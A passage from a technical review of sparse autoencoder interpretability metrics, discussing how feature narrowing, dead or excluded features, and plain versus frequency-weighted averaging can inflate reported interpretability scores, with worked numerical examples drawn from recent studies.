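The purity calculation already counts how many images from a feature's most common class activate the feature. Dividing this count by 50, the number of validation images in the class, would give recall for that class. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report purity but not recall or the distribution of firing frequencies.

Suppose a feature fires on 300 validation images before MonoLoss, and 45 of them belong to its most common class. Its purity could rise from 15% to about 72% in two very different ways:

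| The feature fires on | In its most common class | Purity | Recall for that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 images, before MonoLoss | 45 | 15% | 90% |
| 62 images, after losing only mistakes | 45 | 73% | 90% |
| 7 images, after narrowing | 5 | 71% | 10% |

As purity rises, recall should stay about the same if MonoLoss mainly removes mistakes, and fall if it mainly narrows features. A general fall in recall compared with the same SAE trained without MonoLoss would be strong evidence of narrowing. Low recall for a single feature would not prove that the feature is narrow, because its concept may not match an ImageNet class. A snow detector, for instance, will miss most images of any dog breed.

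### Other ways to train for interpretability

Jacquier and colleagues raised the score without including it in the loss, by penalising the activations that the TopK rule discards so that a feature responds strongly only to images on which it is among the top *k*. For the supervised ViT on Open Images with *k* = 64, the mean score rose from 0.129 to 0.217 and R² went from 0.704 to 0.706. No features were dead on the test set with or without the penalty.

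Average firing frequency stayed the same because *k* was unchanged and no features died, so a general fall in firing cannot explain this gain. Some features may still have become narrower while others fired more. Jacquier and colleagues also chose the penalty strength that gave the highest score without making reconstruction worse, so the score influenced the result indirectly.

The same study shows that features can still die under a fixed budget. Jacquier and colleagues applied the penalty only to features that were among the top *k* for at least one image in the batch. When they removed this restriction, the number of dead features on CLIP and Open Images with *k* = 32 rose from 40 to 2,514, or 31% of the dictionary. A feature outside the top *k* on every image gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so nothing counteracts the penalty. MonoLoss also leaves out inactive features,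 so it puts no further pressure on them, but it does not revive them.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) trains the model that writes the explanations, using feature activations as the reward. This kind of training changes the explanations and leaves the features as they are, so it cannot make a feature narrower.

Labels make it possible to penalise missed cases directly. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, reserved one feature of a language-model SAE for each labelled concept, such as toxic language, Shakespearean style or telephone numbers. They added a binary cross-entropy loss to the reconstruction loss. For a feature with output *f* between 0 and 1, it is

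$$L_c = -\,y\log f - (1-y)\log(1-f)$$

where *y* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The loss is high if *f* is close to 0 when the concept is present, and also if *f* is close to 1 when it is absent.

Narrowing a feature therefore increases its loss. Suppose half the texts contain the concept, and a feature outputs 0.99 on a tenth of those and 0.01 on everything else. It never fires on the wrong text, but its average loss is about 2.08, three times that of a feature that always outputs 0.5. Its coherence score could still be high, because the score would not count the nine tenths of concept texts that the feature missed.

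Härle and colleagues tested the method on the language model Llama 3 8B. The average accuracy of the best single feature for a concept rose from 0.70 to 0.86, and their Feature Monosemanticity Score rose from 0.27 to 0.52. The score multiplies this accuracy by the average of two terms: how much accuracy falls when the best feature is removed, and how little it improves when other features are added. Missed cases lower the accuracy, so a narrow feature cannot get a high score just by being precise. If half the texts contain the concept, a feature that detects it in a tenth of those texts and has no false positives has an accuracy of only 0.55.

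The method works only for concepts that someone has labelled. Härle and colleagues trained on at most 24 concepts at a time, in a dictionary of 24,576 features. The remaining features had no labels, so the added loss did not penalise their missed cases.

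## Dead features and who is counted in the average

A dictionary's mean score can rise even if none of its features improves. A feature that never fires on the test sample has no activating inputs to compare or explain, so many studies leave it out of the mean. If the features that stop firing are mostly poor ones, the mean over the rest goes up. How much it rises depends on how many features stop firing, which ones, and how a study treats features it cannot score.

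### How features die

Training adjusts a feature's encoder weights according to the gradient, which measures how a small change in the feature's activation would affect the loss. The gradient is zero on any input where the feature is inactive, so if a feature is inactive on every input, its encoder weights stop changing. It can become active again only if something else changes, such as the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ that all features share or the activations of competing features.

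Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that many features are already in this state before training begins. The cause is the mean of the activation vectors, μ. At the start, the biases are zero, and the encoder's value for feature *i*, before ReLU or TopK, is

$$w_i \cdot a = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (a - \mu)$$

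where $w_i$ holds the feature's encoder weights and *a* is the activation vector. The first term is the same for every input, and only the second depends on what the input contains. Suppose one position in the vector is always close to 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on that position starts at −10 on every input, and the other positions cannot make up the difference. A feature with a weight of +0.01 starts at +10 and fires on everything. Only features with a weight near zero on that position respond to the content of the input.

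In a TopK SAE, a feature can also be dead despite positive pre-activations if at least *k* other features have higher pre-activations on every input.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem with the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where σ lists the standard deviation of each position. If the initial weights point in random directions, the constant term has a roughly normal distribution across features, with a spread proportional to ‖μ‖. The varying term has a spread proportional to ‖σ‖. Over *N* inputs, the varying term reaches about *C* standard deviations at most, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 inputs, *C* is 4.26. A feature is dead if its constant term is too far below zero for even the largest variation to lift it. In a TopK SAE, it has to reach the level of the top *k* features instead of zero.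 The expected shares of dead features are

$$P_{\text{ReLU}} = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P_{\text{TopK}} \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of features. With *k* = 64 and 8,192 features, $t_k$ is 2.42. At γ = 15, the formulas give 39% for ReLU and 98% for TopK. Two real cases with γ near 15, AlphaFold3 (a model that predicts protein structures) and one layer of the protein model ESM3, did start with about 98% of their features dead.

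Simon and colleagues count a feature as dead if it never fires on 100,000 held-out examples. Across 454 model-layer combinations from language, vision, protein and genomic models, the rank correlation between γ and the initial share of dead features was 0.89 for TopK and 0.82 for ReLU. Differences remained after training, when SAEs with identical settings had almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3. Across the layers of ESM3, the share ranged from about 20% to 80%.

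Features can also die during training. One ReLU SAE in the same study, trained on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, started with no dead features, but about 80% of its features died under the strongest sparsity penalty. Researchers who increase sparsity to get more coherent features may therefore also change which features are left to score.

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose that features can also die when many dictionary directions are nearly parallel. Several different sparse codes can then reconstruct an input about equally well, and a small change in the input can switch the best code from one feature to another. A single-layer encoder cannot reproduce these abrupt switches, and some features end up never activating. On artificial data built from highly similar directions, 97.7% of features died in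 a TopK SAE with an L0 of 16, compared with 41% in an SAE with two extra loss terms. One term adjusts each feature's sparsity penalty to its average activation, and the other penalises squared activations, which makes the best code more stable.

In SAEs with 131,072 features trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, 80% to 88% of features were dead with TopK, compared with 39% to 55% with the new method. But the new method explained less of the variance, 0.20 compared with 0.51 for TopK at an L0 of about 32. On the much smaller Pythia 70M, at an L0 of about 16, the new method had more dead features than TopK, 6.6% compared with 2.3%. None of these SAEs used the auxiliary loss that normally accompanies TopK, so the Llama figures show how many features die without a remedy and are not typical of TopK SAEs in general.

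### Remedies and their limits

The early remedy was resampling, in which Bricken and colleagues periodically gave dead features new weights that pointed them towards inputs the SAE reconstructed badly. Larger dictionaries made the problem worse. Gao and colleagues mention an SAE with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive. In their own tests on GPT-2, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures.

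Their solution was an auxiliary loss that gives dead features something to learn. During training, it flags features that have been silent for 10 million tokens. It then takes the SAE's reconstruction error, $e = a - \hat{a}$, and uses the flagged features with the highest values, typically 512 of them, to produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of that error. The full loss is

$$L = \|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

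with α typically 1/32. The flagged features get a gradient that pushes them towards whatever the active features fail to reconstruct, at a cost of about 10% more computation. Gao and colleagues also started each feature's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder column. With both measures, only 7% of the features were dead in an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4.

The auxiliary loss works less well when γ is high. For one layer of ESM3 with γ near 8, Simon and colleagues found that about 75% of features were dead without the loss and 25% with it. The loss applies ReLU before using the dead features, so a feature whose value is negative on every input still gets no gradient. Such a feature can recover only as $b_{\text{dec}}$ learns the mean, which takes longer when the mean is larger. On artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after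 two million training steps.

A simpler remedy is to set $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the centre of the activations before training, which removes the constant term. On the same ESM3 layer, this left almost no dead features at any point in training. Bricken and colleagues had done this in 2023, but later work often dropped the step, and nobody had explained when it was necessary.

A few tokens with extreme activations can pull the arithmetic mean far from the typical activation. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, centring activations on the arithmetic mean raised the initial share of dead features from 58% to 92%. Centring on the geometric median, which extreme tokens affect much less, lowered the share to zero.

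For Evo1, a model of DNA, 73% of features were still dead at the start after centring. Four of the model's 4,096 principal directions hold 99% of the variance, so TopK nearly always selects features aligned with those few directions. Rescaling the activations so that every direction had the same variance reduced the share of dead features at the start to zero.

### Features that are almost dead

Whether a rare feature counts as dead depends on the size of the sample. A feature that fires on a share *p* of inputs, independently from one input to the next, stays silent on all *N* inputs with probability

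$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A feature that fires once per million inputs has a 90% chance of looking dead on 100,000 examples, but only a 0.005% chance on 10 million tokens. Rates of dead features are therefore hard to compare between studies with different sample sizes. Simon and colleagues found that the share of dead features in their SAEs levelled off at around 100,000 examples, which suggests that few of the silent features were merely rare.

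In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability and Accuracy* (2025), Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues call a feature almost dead if it fires on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, letting only the *k* = 128 strongest features fire on each input, and then lowered *k* to 64 and 32 without retraining. More features became almost dead as *k* fell, because a feature stopped firing on inputs where it was no longer among the *k* strongest. The number rose more slowly in an SAE trained to reconstruct the activations at every *k* up to 128.

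Changing *k* after training can change which features the average includes, even with the weights fixed, because some features that fire often enough to be scored at *k* = 128 may not do so at *k* = 32. The SAE trained at every *k* had nearly the same mean automated interpretability score at both values. That is a good sign, but the two means may not cover the same features.

Almost-dead features can make up most of a dictionary. Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, repeated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another small language model, using a dictionary of 16,384 features. None of the features was completely dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens. These rare features formed a separate peak in the distribution of firing frequencies, so they were not the tail of the normal features.

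These ultra-rare features had almost the same encoder direction. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with the mean direction was above 0.95, and on one input 95% of them fired together. Their decoder directions had little in common. Nanda could not find a meaning for the shared encoder direction. Removing the whole cluster lowered the score for how well the reconstruction preserved the language model's predictions only from 92% to 91%, where 100% means no damage. A second SAE with a different random seed found nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.96. When Nanda forced a new SAE to avoid that direction, another cluster formed around a different one.

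A reader of the replication suggested that these features were still dying. The sparsity penalty lowers a useless feature's activation whenever it fires, and a feature fires least often when it points in a direction where nearly all inputs fall on the negative side. Many dying features would then converge on the same direction. They would also take very long to die completely, because their weights change only when they fire.

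This explains the shared encoder direction, and Nanda found it persuasive. It also predicts that the features should become steadily rarer, but late in training they became more frequent, going from below 1 in 100,000 tokens to between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 10,000. The cluster may also depend on the training method. Bricken and colleagues used a more elaborate form of resampling and found only 4% of features dead and 7% ultra-rare, and Nanda later found few ultra-rare features in SAEs trained on a two-layer model.

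Including or excluding such a cluster can greatly change the share of features that seem interpretable. Of the first eight features that Nanda examined outside the cluster, six seemed interpretable, while those in the cluster generally did not. Eight features are too few for a reliable estimate, but they would put the interpretable share at 75% outside the cluster and 30% among all features.

Resampling can also remove good detectors. Nanda replaced features that fired on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens and noted that this would stop the SAE from learning features for concepts that rare.

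### What deaths do to the mean

Suppose 60 of a dictionary's 100 features score 0.6 and the other 40 score 0.2, for a mean of 0.44. If the 40 low-scoring features die, the mean over the remaining features is 0.60, although none of those features has changed. Counting the dead features as zero instead lowers the mean to 0.36. The table compares this with other ways of losing 40 features.

| | Mean over active features | Mean with dead features at zero | Features scoring 0.6 |
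|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 0.44 | 0.44 | 60 |
| The 40 poor features die | 0.60 | 0.36 | 60 |
| 40 features die at random | 0.44 | 0.26 | 36 |
| 40 good features die | 0.33 | 0.20 | 20 |

The mean score over active features rises only if the dead features would have scored below average. If a share *d* of the features dies, the mean rises by *d* times the difference between the surviving features' mean score and the mean score of the others before they died. In the example, the rise is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.16.

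How dead features affect the mean score of the survivors depends on why they died. A feature killed by an unlucky initial direction has not yet learned anything, so there is no reason to expect that it would have scored badly. Such deaths may even lower the mean. If 72% of the features are dead, a fixed TopK budget makes the survivors fire 3.6 times as often on average, so each one covers more varied inputs and is likely to be less coherent. Deaths from sparsity pressure, or from a training objective such as MonoLoss, are more likely to raise the mean, because they can remove features that contribute little or score poorly.

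Simon and colleagues give an example where the mean over surviving features would mislead in the other direction. They calculated MonoSemanticity scores for two SAEs trained on ESM3 and plotted all 8,192 features from best to worst, with dead features at zero. The ordinary SAE had about 1,400 active features. The centred SAE had about 5,000 features with non-zero scores, and about twice as many features above 0.5 as the ordinary one. But the share of scored features above 0.5 fell by more than 40%, because the number of scored features grew by a factor of about 3.6. Reporting only this percentage would make it look as if centring had made the SAE worse.

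Other evidence suggests that the centred SAE was better. In a separate comparison with *k* = 16, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one feature that detected them with an F1 score above 0.7 (F1 combines precision and recall). The count rose from 73 to 127 with centring.

Counting dead features as zero can also make equally useful dictionaries score differently. A dictionary with 4,000 good features and 4,000 dead ones explains as much as the 4,000 good features alone, but its mean score is half as high. The zeros reflect how much of the dictionary is in use, which is useful to know but differs from how interpretable the active features are. The number of features that score above a fixed threshold avoids this problem, because dead features don't affect it.

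### Active features that studies leave out

Studies also leave out some features that do fire, usually for the sound reason that a few examples are not enough to judge a feature. A language model that sees only two texts may write an explanation that fits them by coincidence, and a coherence score based on a single pair of images is mostly noise.

Studies differ in which features they include in an average, and some use different rules for different measures. In the MonoLoss experiments, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues counted features without a valid score as zero in the mean MonoSemanticity score, but averaged class purity over active features only. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* averages the Tversky score over features with a non-zero score. Any pair of activating images has some overlap, so a feature scores zero only if it had no pair to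 compare.

SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) scores a selection of features for automated interpretability. The test requires texts that activate the feature, both to write the explanation and to check it, so dead features cannot be scored. The result therefore estimates interpretability only for features that fire often enough to test, and a dictionary could have many dead features without getting a lower score.

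Tian and colleagues describe in unusual detail which features they exclude from their study of sensitivity. A feature must have at least 15 activating texts in a sample of 2 million tokens, which rules out features that fire on fewer than about 1 in 130,000 tokens. It must also still fire on at least 90% of its examples after they are cut to the 10 tokens on either side of the activating token. This second rule removes features that depend on longer context. Without it, a feature could fail to fire on a test text only because the text was too short, and the study would wrongly record low sensitivity.

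| SAEs in the study | Average share of features excluded |
|---|---|
| 4,000 to 65,000 features (SAEBench) | about 35% |
| 65,000 features (GemmaScope) | 51% |
| 1 million features (GemmaScope) | 79% |

These percentages appear to cover only the second rule. At a width of one million, for instance, 485 of 2,278 evaluated features remained, but features with fewer than 15 examples had probably been excluded before the 2,278 were counted. The study could therefore leave out a larger share of the whole dictionary.

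Tian and colleagues report that the second rule raised the average sensitivity across the 112 SAEBench SAEs from 0.830 to 0.983 by excluding features, without changing any of them. The difference implies that the excluded features averaged roughly 0.55. Some of these may have been good features that needed more context and others may have been unreliable, but the average does not show how many were of each kind.

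Most studies do not report a mean for the features they exclude, but readers can still work out its possible range if they know how many there were. If a study scores a share *s* of the features on a scale from 0 to 1 and finds a mean of *m*, the mean over all features must lie between

$$s\,m \quad \text{and} \quad s\,m + (1 - s)$$

Scoring every excluded feature as zero gives the lower bound, and scoring each as perfect gives the upper bound. For the SAEBench SAEs, the reported value is 0.830, and the bounds are 0.63 and 0.99. For the SAEs with one million features, 79% of the evaluated features were excluded and the rest had a mean sensitivity of about 0.86, so the mean over all evaluated features could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.97.

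A score of zero is pessimistic for a feature that fires but has too few examples. It can be far too low in automated interpretability, where guessing scores 0.5 if half the test texts activate the feature. The bound is still useful because it shows how much of a result depends on features that nobody has judged. Exclusion is a bigger problem when the excluded share differs between the SAEs being compared, as it does here between widths. Tian and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with other cut-offs for the second rule, and the ranking of the widths stayed the same.

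More data can reduce the number of features excluded for rarity. A feature that fires once per million tokens will provide two examples in 2 million tokens and 15 in about 15 million. Tian and colleagues suggest extending their test to rarer features and longer texts, which would also include some of the features previously left out because they need more context.

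## How averaging over features favours rare ones

A dictionary's mean score usually weights every scored feature equally, so a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 counts as much as one that fires on half of all tokens. Rare features largely determine this mean because they greatly outnumber frequent ones. The firing frequencies of all features add up to L0, the average number of features active per token. With an L0 of 64, at most 128 features can fire on half the tokens or more, whether the dictionary has 16,000 features or a million.

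### Plain and frequency-weighted means

Let $s_i$ be the score of feature *i*, $p_i$ its firing frequency and *n* the number of features. The two averages are

$$\text{plain mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{weighted mean} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The plain mean is the expected score of a feature picked at random from the dictionary, while the weighted mean is the expected score of an activation picked at random from all activations on a body of text.

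In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) recommend reporting the weighted mean alongside the plain one. Someone who runs a prompt through a model and looks at the active features wants those features to be interpretable. Removing an uninterpretable feature that fires constantly helps this person more than removing one that hardly ever fires, but both removals count equally in the plain mean. In earlier work, the team had sampled features uniformly, leaving out those with too few examples.

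The gap between the two averages depends only on how frequency and score vary together. The mean of $p_i s_i$ equals the product of the two means plus their covariance, so dividing by the mean frequency $\bar{p}$ gives

$$\text{weighted mean} - \text{plain mean} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p, s)}{\bar{p}}$$

If frequency and score are uncorrelated, the two averages are equal. If frequent features tend to score worse, the plain mean is higher.

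### A dictionary of word pairs

Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which nearly every feature in a dictionary detects just one specific pair of words, and a small block of dense features, which fire very often, reconstructs everything else.

Such a block is easy to build with two features for each entry of the activation vector, one that copies the entry when it is positive and another that copies it when it is negative. A vector with 1,152 entries needs 2,304 features. Together they reproduce any vector exactly, so measuring reconstruction error would not reveal that they only restate the model's original neurons. Each feature fires on about half of all tokens. The table shows a dictionary of 131,072 features, made up of this block and word-pair detectors, with scores chosen for illustration.

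| | Features | Firing frequency | Score | Share of features | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense block | 2,304 | 50% | 0.10 | 1.8% | 99.9% |
| Word pairs | 128,768 | 0.001% | 0.95 | 98.2% | 0.1% |

The plain mean is

$$\frac{2304 \times 0.10 + 128768 \times 0.95}{131072} \approx 0.94$$

and the weighted mean is

$$\frac{2304 \times 0.5 \times 0.10 + 128768 \times 0.00001 \times 0.95}{2304 \times 0.5 + 128768 \times 0.00001} \approx 0.10$$

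On a typical token, about 1,152 dense features and one word-pair detector are active. Anyone reading the model's state from this dictionary would learn almost nothing, even though its plain mean score is excellent. This kind of inflation does not require narrow or dead features, because each word-pair detector may have perfect precision and recall for its own pair.

An L0 of 1,153 would make this dictionary look suspicious, but a milder version would have an ordinary L0. If 100 dense features each fire on half of all tokens and the other 130,972 each fire on one token in 10,000, L0 is 63. If the dense features again score 0.10 and the others 0.95, the plain mean is 0.95 and the weighted mean is 0.28. However, reconstruction would be worse because a block of 100 features could not copy the whole vector.

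### Scores and frequency in a language model

Smith and colleagues compared the two averages on real SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their automated score is the rank correlation between a feature's real activations and the activations that a language model predicts from its explanation. They tested TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. (A Gated SAE decides whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires.)

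The plain means showed no clear pattern, although Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher than JumpReLU SAEs at a given L0. The weighted means fell as L0 rose for nearly all the SAEs. Weighting also changed the ranking. Gated SAEs had the best weighted means at low L0. A modified JumpReLU SAE, designed to have fewer dense features, tended to have a higher weighted mean than the standard version, and its score rose at high L0 while the others fell. Smith and colleagues have no explanation for that rise.

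The team grouped the features of the standard and modified JumpReLU SAEs by firing frequency and found that more frequent features scored lower at every level of sparsity. By the covariance formula, the plain mean exceeds the weighted mean when scores fall as frequency rises. However, some features of the modified SAEs were still both frequent and interpretable.

### Why the sparsity penalty allows dense features

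A standard JumpReLU SAE pays a penalty for each feature that is active on a token. Averaged over many tokens, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i = \lambda\, n\, \bar{p}$$

where λ sets its strength. It depends on the mean firing frequency and not on how the frequencies are spread. A dictionary of 1,000 features has an L0 of 10 if every feature fires on 1% of tokens, and also if five features fire on every token and the other 995 fire on about 0.5%. Both dictionaries pay the same penalty, so training will favour whichever reconstructs the activations better. TopK SAEs fix L0 directly and are equally indifferent to the spread.

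The modified SAE adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency. The penalty can be written as

$$\lambda \sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the frequency at which the two terms are equal. Well below $p_0$ the penalty is almost the same as before, and well above it the squared term dominates. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens pays 1% more than under the standard penalty, while one that fires on half of all tokens pays six times as much. For the two dictionaries of 1,000 features, the sum is now 11 when the frequencies are equal and about 60 when five features always fire.

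Smith and colleagues kept the linear term because a purely quadratic penalty would put too little pressure on very rare features. With the mean frequency held fixed, a quadratic penalty would minimise the variance of the frequencies, pushing all features towards the same frequency. This would be a poor fit for concepts that differ widely in how common they are.

The combined penalty removed most of the dense features and left the rest of the frequency distribution nearly unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with a standard JumpReLU SAE at the same L0, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

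It is less clear whether this makes the features better. Smith and colleagues point out that some dense features may represent something real that nobody has yet learned to interpret. They also warn that training might split one dense feature into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret. If a feature with a frequency of 0.5 and a score of 0.1 splits into ten features with a frequency of 0.05 and the same score, the weighted mean does not change. But if the ten new features score higher because each covers a narrower range of inputs, the weighted mean rises, even if together they explain no more than the original feature.

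### Features that dominate the activations

Frequency is only one measure of how much a feature matters, since two features can fire equally often but with very different strength. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, use a feature's share of the total activation on each input, which they call its dominance:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

They average this share over inputs and use it to rank the features of more than 600 SAEs. In the median SAE, 3.3% of the features account for half of all activation, but a plain mean over features gives them only 3.3% of the weight.

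Zhang and Wang score a feature by having a language model read its explanation and rank three texts by how strongly they activate the feature. Random guessing would get the full order right one time in six. The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. This quarter scored lower than the rest in 65% of the SAEs, and the size of the gap depended on the type of SAE.

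| Type of SAE | Accuracy, most dominant quarter | Difference from the rest (percentage points) | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 | yes |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 | yes |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 | yes |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | −3.2 | yes (p = 0.05) |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 | yes |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 | no |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 | no |

P-anneal SAEs gradually change the form of the sparsity penalty during training. Zhang and Wang suspect the two exceptions come from the training settings, which produced very high L0 values in JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. On artificial data with matched sparsity, all 15 JumpReLU SAEs had a significant gap, but only three of the 15 Gated SAEs did.

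These gaps are far smaller than the one in the word-pair example. If the four quarters count equally, the overall mean is about 63.5%. Counting only the most dominant quarter would lower the mean by just 1.7 points, or 4.4 points for BatchTopK. A few extremely dominant features could still score far below their quarter's average.

The study also leaves out the features that matter most in the word-pair example. It included only features that fired in at least 80 of the sampled sequences, and a typical sample had 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens. Features that fire once in 100,000 tokens would almost never qualify, so the study compares more and less dominant features that are all fairly common.

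A difference in firing frequency does not explain the gap either. Zhang and Wang paired each dominant feature with a less dominant one from the same SAE whose frequency rank was within 10 percentile points, and found such partners for 70% of the dominant features. Matching widened the gap from 1.6 to 2.1 points. This is good evidence that a plain mean gives too little weight to dominant features, which are harder to explain, but it is not evidence that firing less often raises a feature's score.

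The gap persisted when Zhang and Wang allowed longer explanations or used a stronger language model to write or judge them. It was less consistent on larger models. The dominant quarter scored lower in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three Qwen3 models. Chance would give about half. The gap also depends on the scoring method. Two SAEs had gaps of about 12 and 10 points in the ranking test, but no gap when the test was only whether the feature fires. Weighting scores from that kind of test by dominance would hardly change the mean.

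### When missed cases count

Zhang and Wang's artificial data helps in interpreting a lower score for dominant features, because the concepts in each input are known. One of their measures is a feature's precision for its best-matching concept, rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1. Across six dictionary widths, the dominant features averaged between 0.08 and 0.09, and the others between 0.10 and 0.11. Because it measures precision, this score ignores inputs where the concept is present but the feature is inactive.

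Correlation with a concept does account for missed cases, and it reverses the order. In 105 of the same SAEs, the highest correlation between a feature and any single concept averaged 0.45 for the dominant quarter of features and 0.27 for the rest. Zhang and Wang note that this correlation measures how well a feature matches its best concept, not whether it detects only that concept. Dominant features correlated even more strongly with pairs of concepts when the presence of either one counted as a match.

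The dominant features in this experiment were therefore less pure, but they tracked their best concept more closely. A score based only on purity would rank them below features that track their best concept less closely.

### Evidence from proteins and chest X-rays

Two studies outside ordinary language models give mixed evidence on how a feature's frequency relates to its interpretability. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structures. They gave a language model four stretches of protein that activate a feature and one chosen from elsewhere, and asked it to pick the odd one out. They found almost no clearly interpretable features in the high-frequency band, but do not give a figure.

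The next test covered 141 features from a lower band, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency. Only 17 reached the 50% accuracy needed to pass, where guessing would give 20%. Lower frequency may have helped, but it was far from enough to make a feature interpretable.

The test itself may also favour less frequent features. The language model mostly relied on which amino acids the feature marked, and a simple rule based on amino acids alone did slightly better, with an accuracy of 36.3% compared with 34.3%. A feature that fires very often cannot single out one amino acid. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so the identity that links precision, recall and firing frequency gives

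$$\text{precision} \le \frac{\text{concept frequency}}{\text{firing frequency}}$$

The most common amino acid makes up only about a tenth of protein sequences, so a feature that fires on 40% of positions can have a precision of at most about 25% for any single amino acid. The SAE in this study is also unusually dense, with 12.5% of its features (256 of 2,048) active at each position.

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* found no correlation between how often a feature fires and its score. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16,384 features on MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays, and scored 99.5% of the features. Each score was the F1 for using a feature's explanation to predict whether the feature fires, with equal numbers of active and inactive examples where possible. Many features scored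 poorly at every frequency, and 46% scored below 0.5.

The most and least frequent features still resemble the pattern in language models. One feature fired on 99.3% of 500,000 sampled token positions and scored 0.40. Another fired on 86.8% and scored 0.67, the same score a judge would get on a balanced test by always predicting that the feature fires. A feature for an elevated hemidiaphragm, where one side of the diaphragm sits higher than normal, fired on only 159 positions (0.03%) and scored 0.97. The active examples for both writing and testing its explanation came from those 159 positions, so the score probably rests on fewer than the 100 active examples used for common features.

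The hemidiaphragm feature could be a good detector of a rare finding, but a second feature in the same dictionary has the same explanation and also scores above 0.85. The two may split the cases between them, which would make each narrow, or they may fire on the same cases and be redundant. Their scores and frequencies are not enough to tell which.

### What a correlation can show

When frequency and score are negatively correlated, the choice of average matters. Adding more rare features of the usual quality can then raise a dictionary's plain mean, even if the features that account for most of the activation stay the same. In the word-pair example, the dense block alone has a mean of 0.10. Adding an equal number of word-pair detectors raises the plain mean to 0.53 but leaves the weighted mean at 0.10.

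The correlation cannot show why the rare features score well, because several explanations would produce the same downward slope. Rare features may be clean detectors of rare concepts, or narrow detectors of common ones. Frequent features may score badly because they mix unrelated concepts, because their concept is hard to put into words, or because the test favours specific patterns.

The correlation also compares different features, whereas inflation through narrowing occurs when the same feature starts to fire less and its score rises. The lack of a correlation in the radiology SAE therefore does not rule out such inflation. Narrowing could have raised the scores of some features while other rare features scored badly for lack of training, leaving no overall trend.

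### The limits of weighting by frequency

Weighting by frequency corrects the word-pair example, but it creates other problems. A dead feature has a weight of zero, so even counting its score as zero does not lower the mean. If $m$ is the current weighted mean, a small change in the frequency of feature *i*, with all scores held fixed, changes the mean at the rate

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial p_i} = \frac{s_i - m}{\sum_j p_j}$$

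The mean therefore rises whenever a feature with a below-average score fires less, and the gain continues until the feature is dead.

Rare features also have almost no effect on the weighted mean. In the radiology SAE, where an average of 256 features are active per position, the hemidiaphragm feature has about one 800,000th of the total weight. The poorly explained feature that fires on 99.3% of positions has more than 3,000 times as much. If the hemidiaphragm score fell from 0.97 to zero, the weighted mean would barely change, although a radiologist might care far more about that feature than about one that is nearly always on.

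The weights also depend on the sample. A feature for chat formatting, for example, would have a large weight in a sample of conversations and almost none in a sample of novels. Smith and colleagues found it hard to compare automated scores between SAEs trained on different mixtures of data, because the scores depended strongly on the test dataset.

Weighting features by how often they fire also does not penalise narrow features that jointly cover a concept. If a dog detector with a coherence score of 0.80 splits into ten features that each fire on a different tenth of the same images and score 0.95, the weighted mean rises because the ten features together have the same weight as the original.

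Zhang and Wang describe a related pattern in real SAEs, which they call feature sharding, where features fire in different contexts but have nearly the same decoder direction. In one SAE, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times, but together on only seven tokens. Adding either direction to the model's activations still made the same next word more likely. Each feature can have a simple explanation even though neither covers all the contexts in which that direction is used.

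### Scores by frequency band

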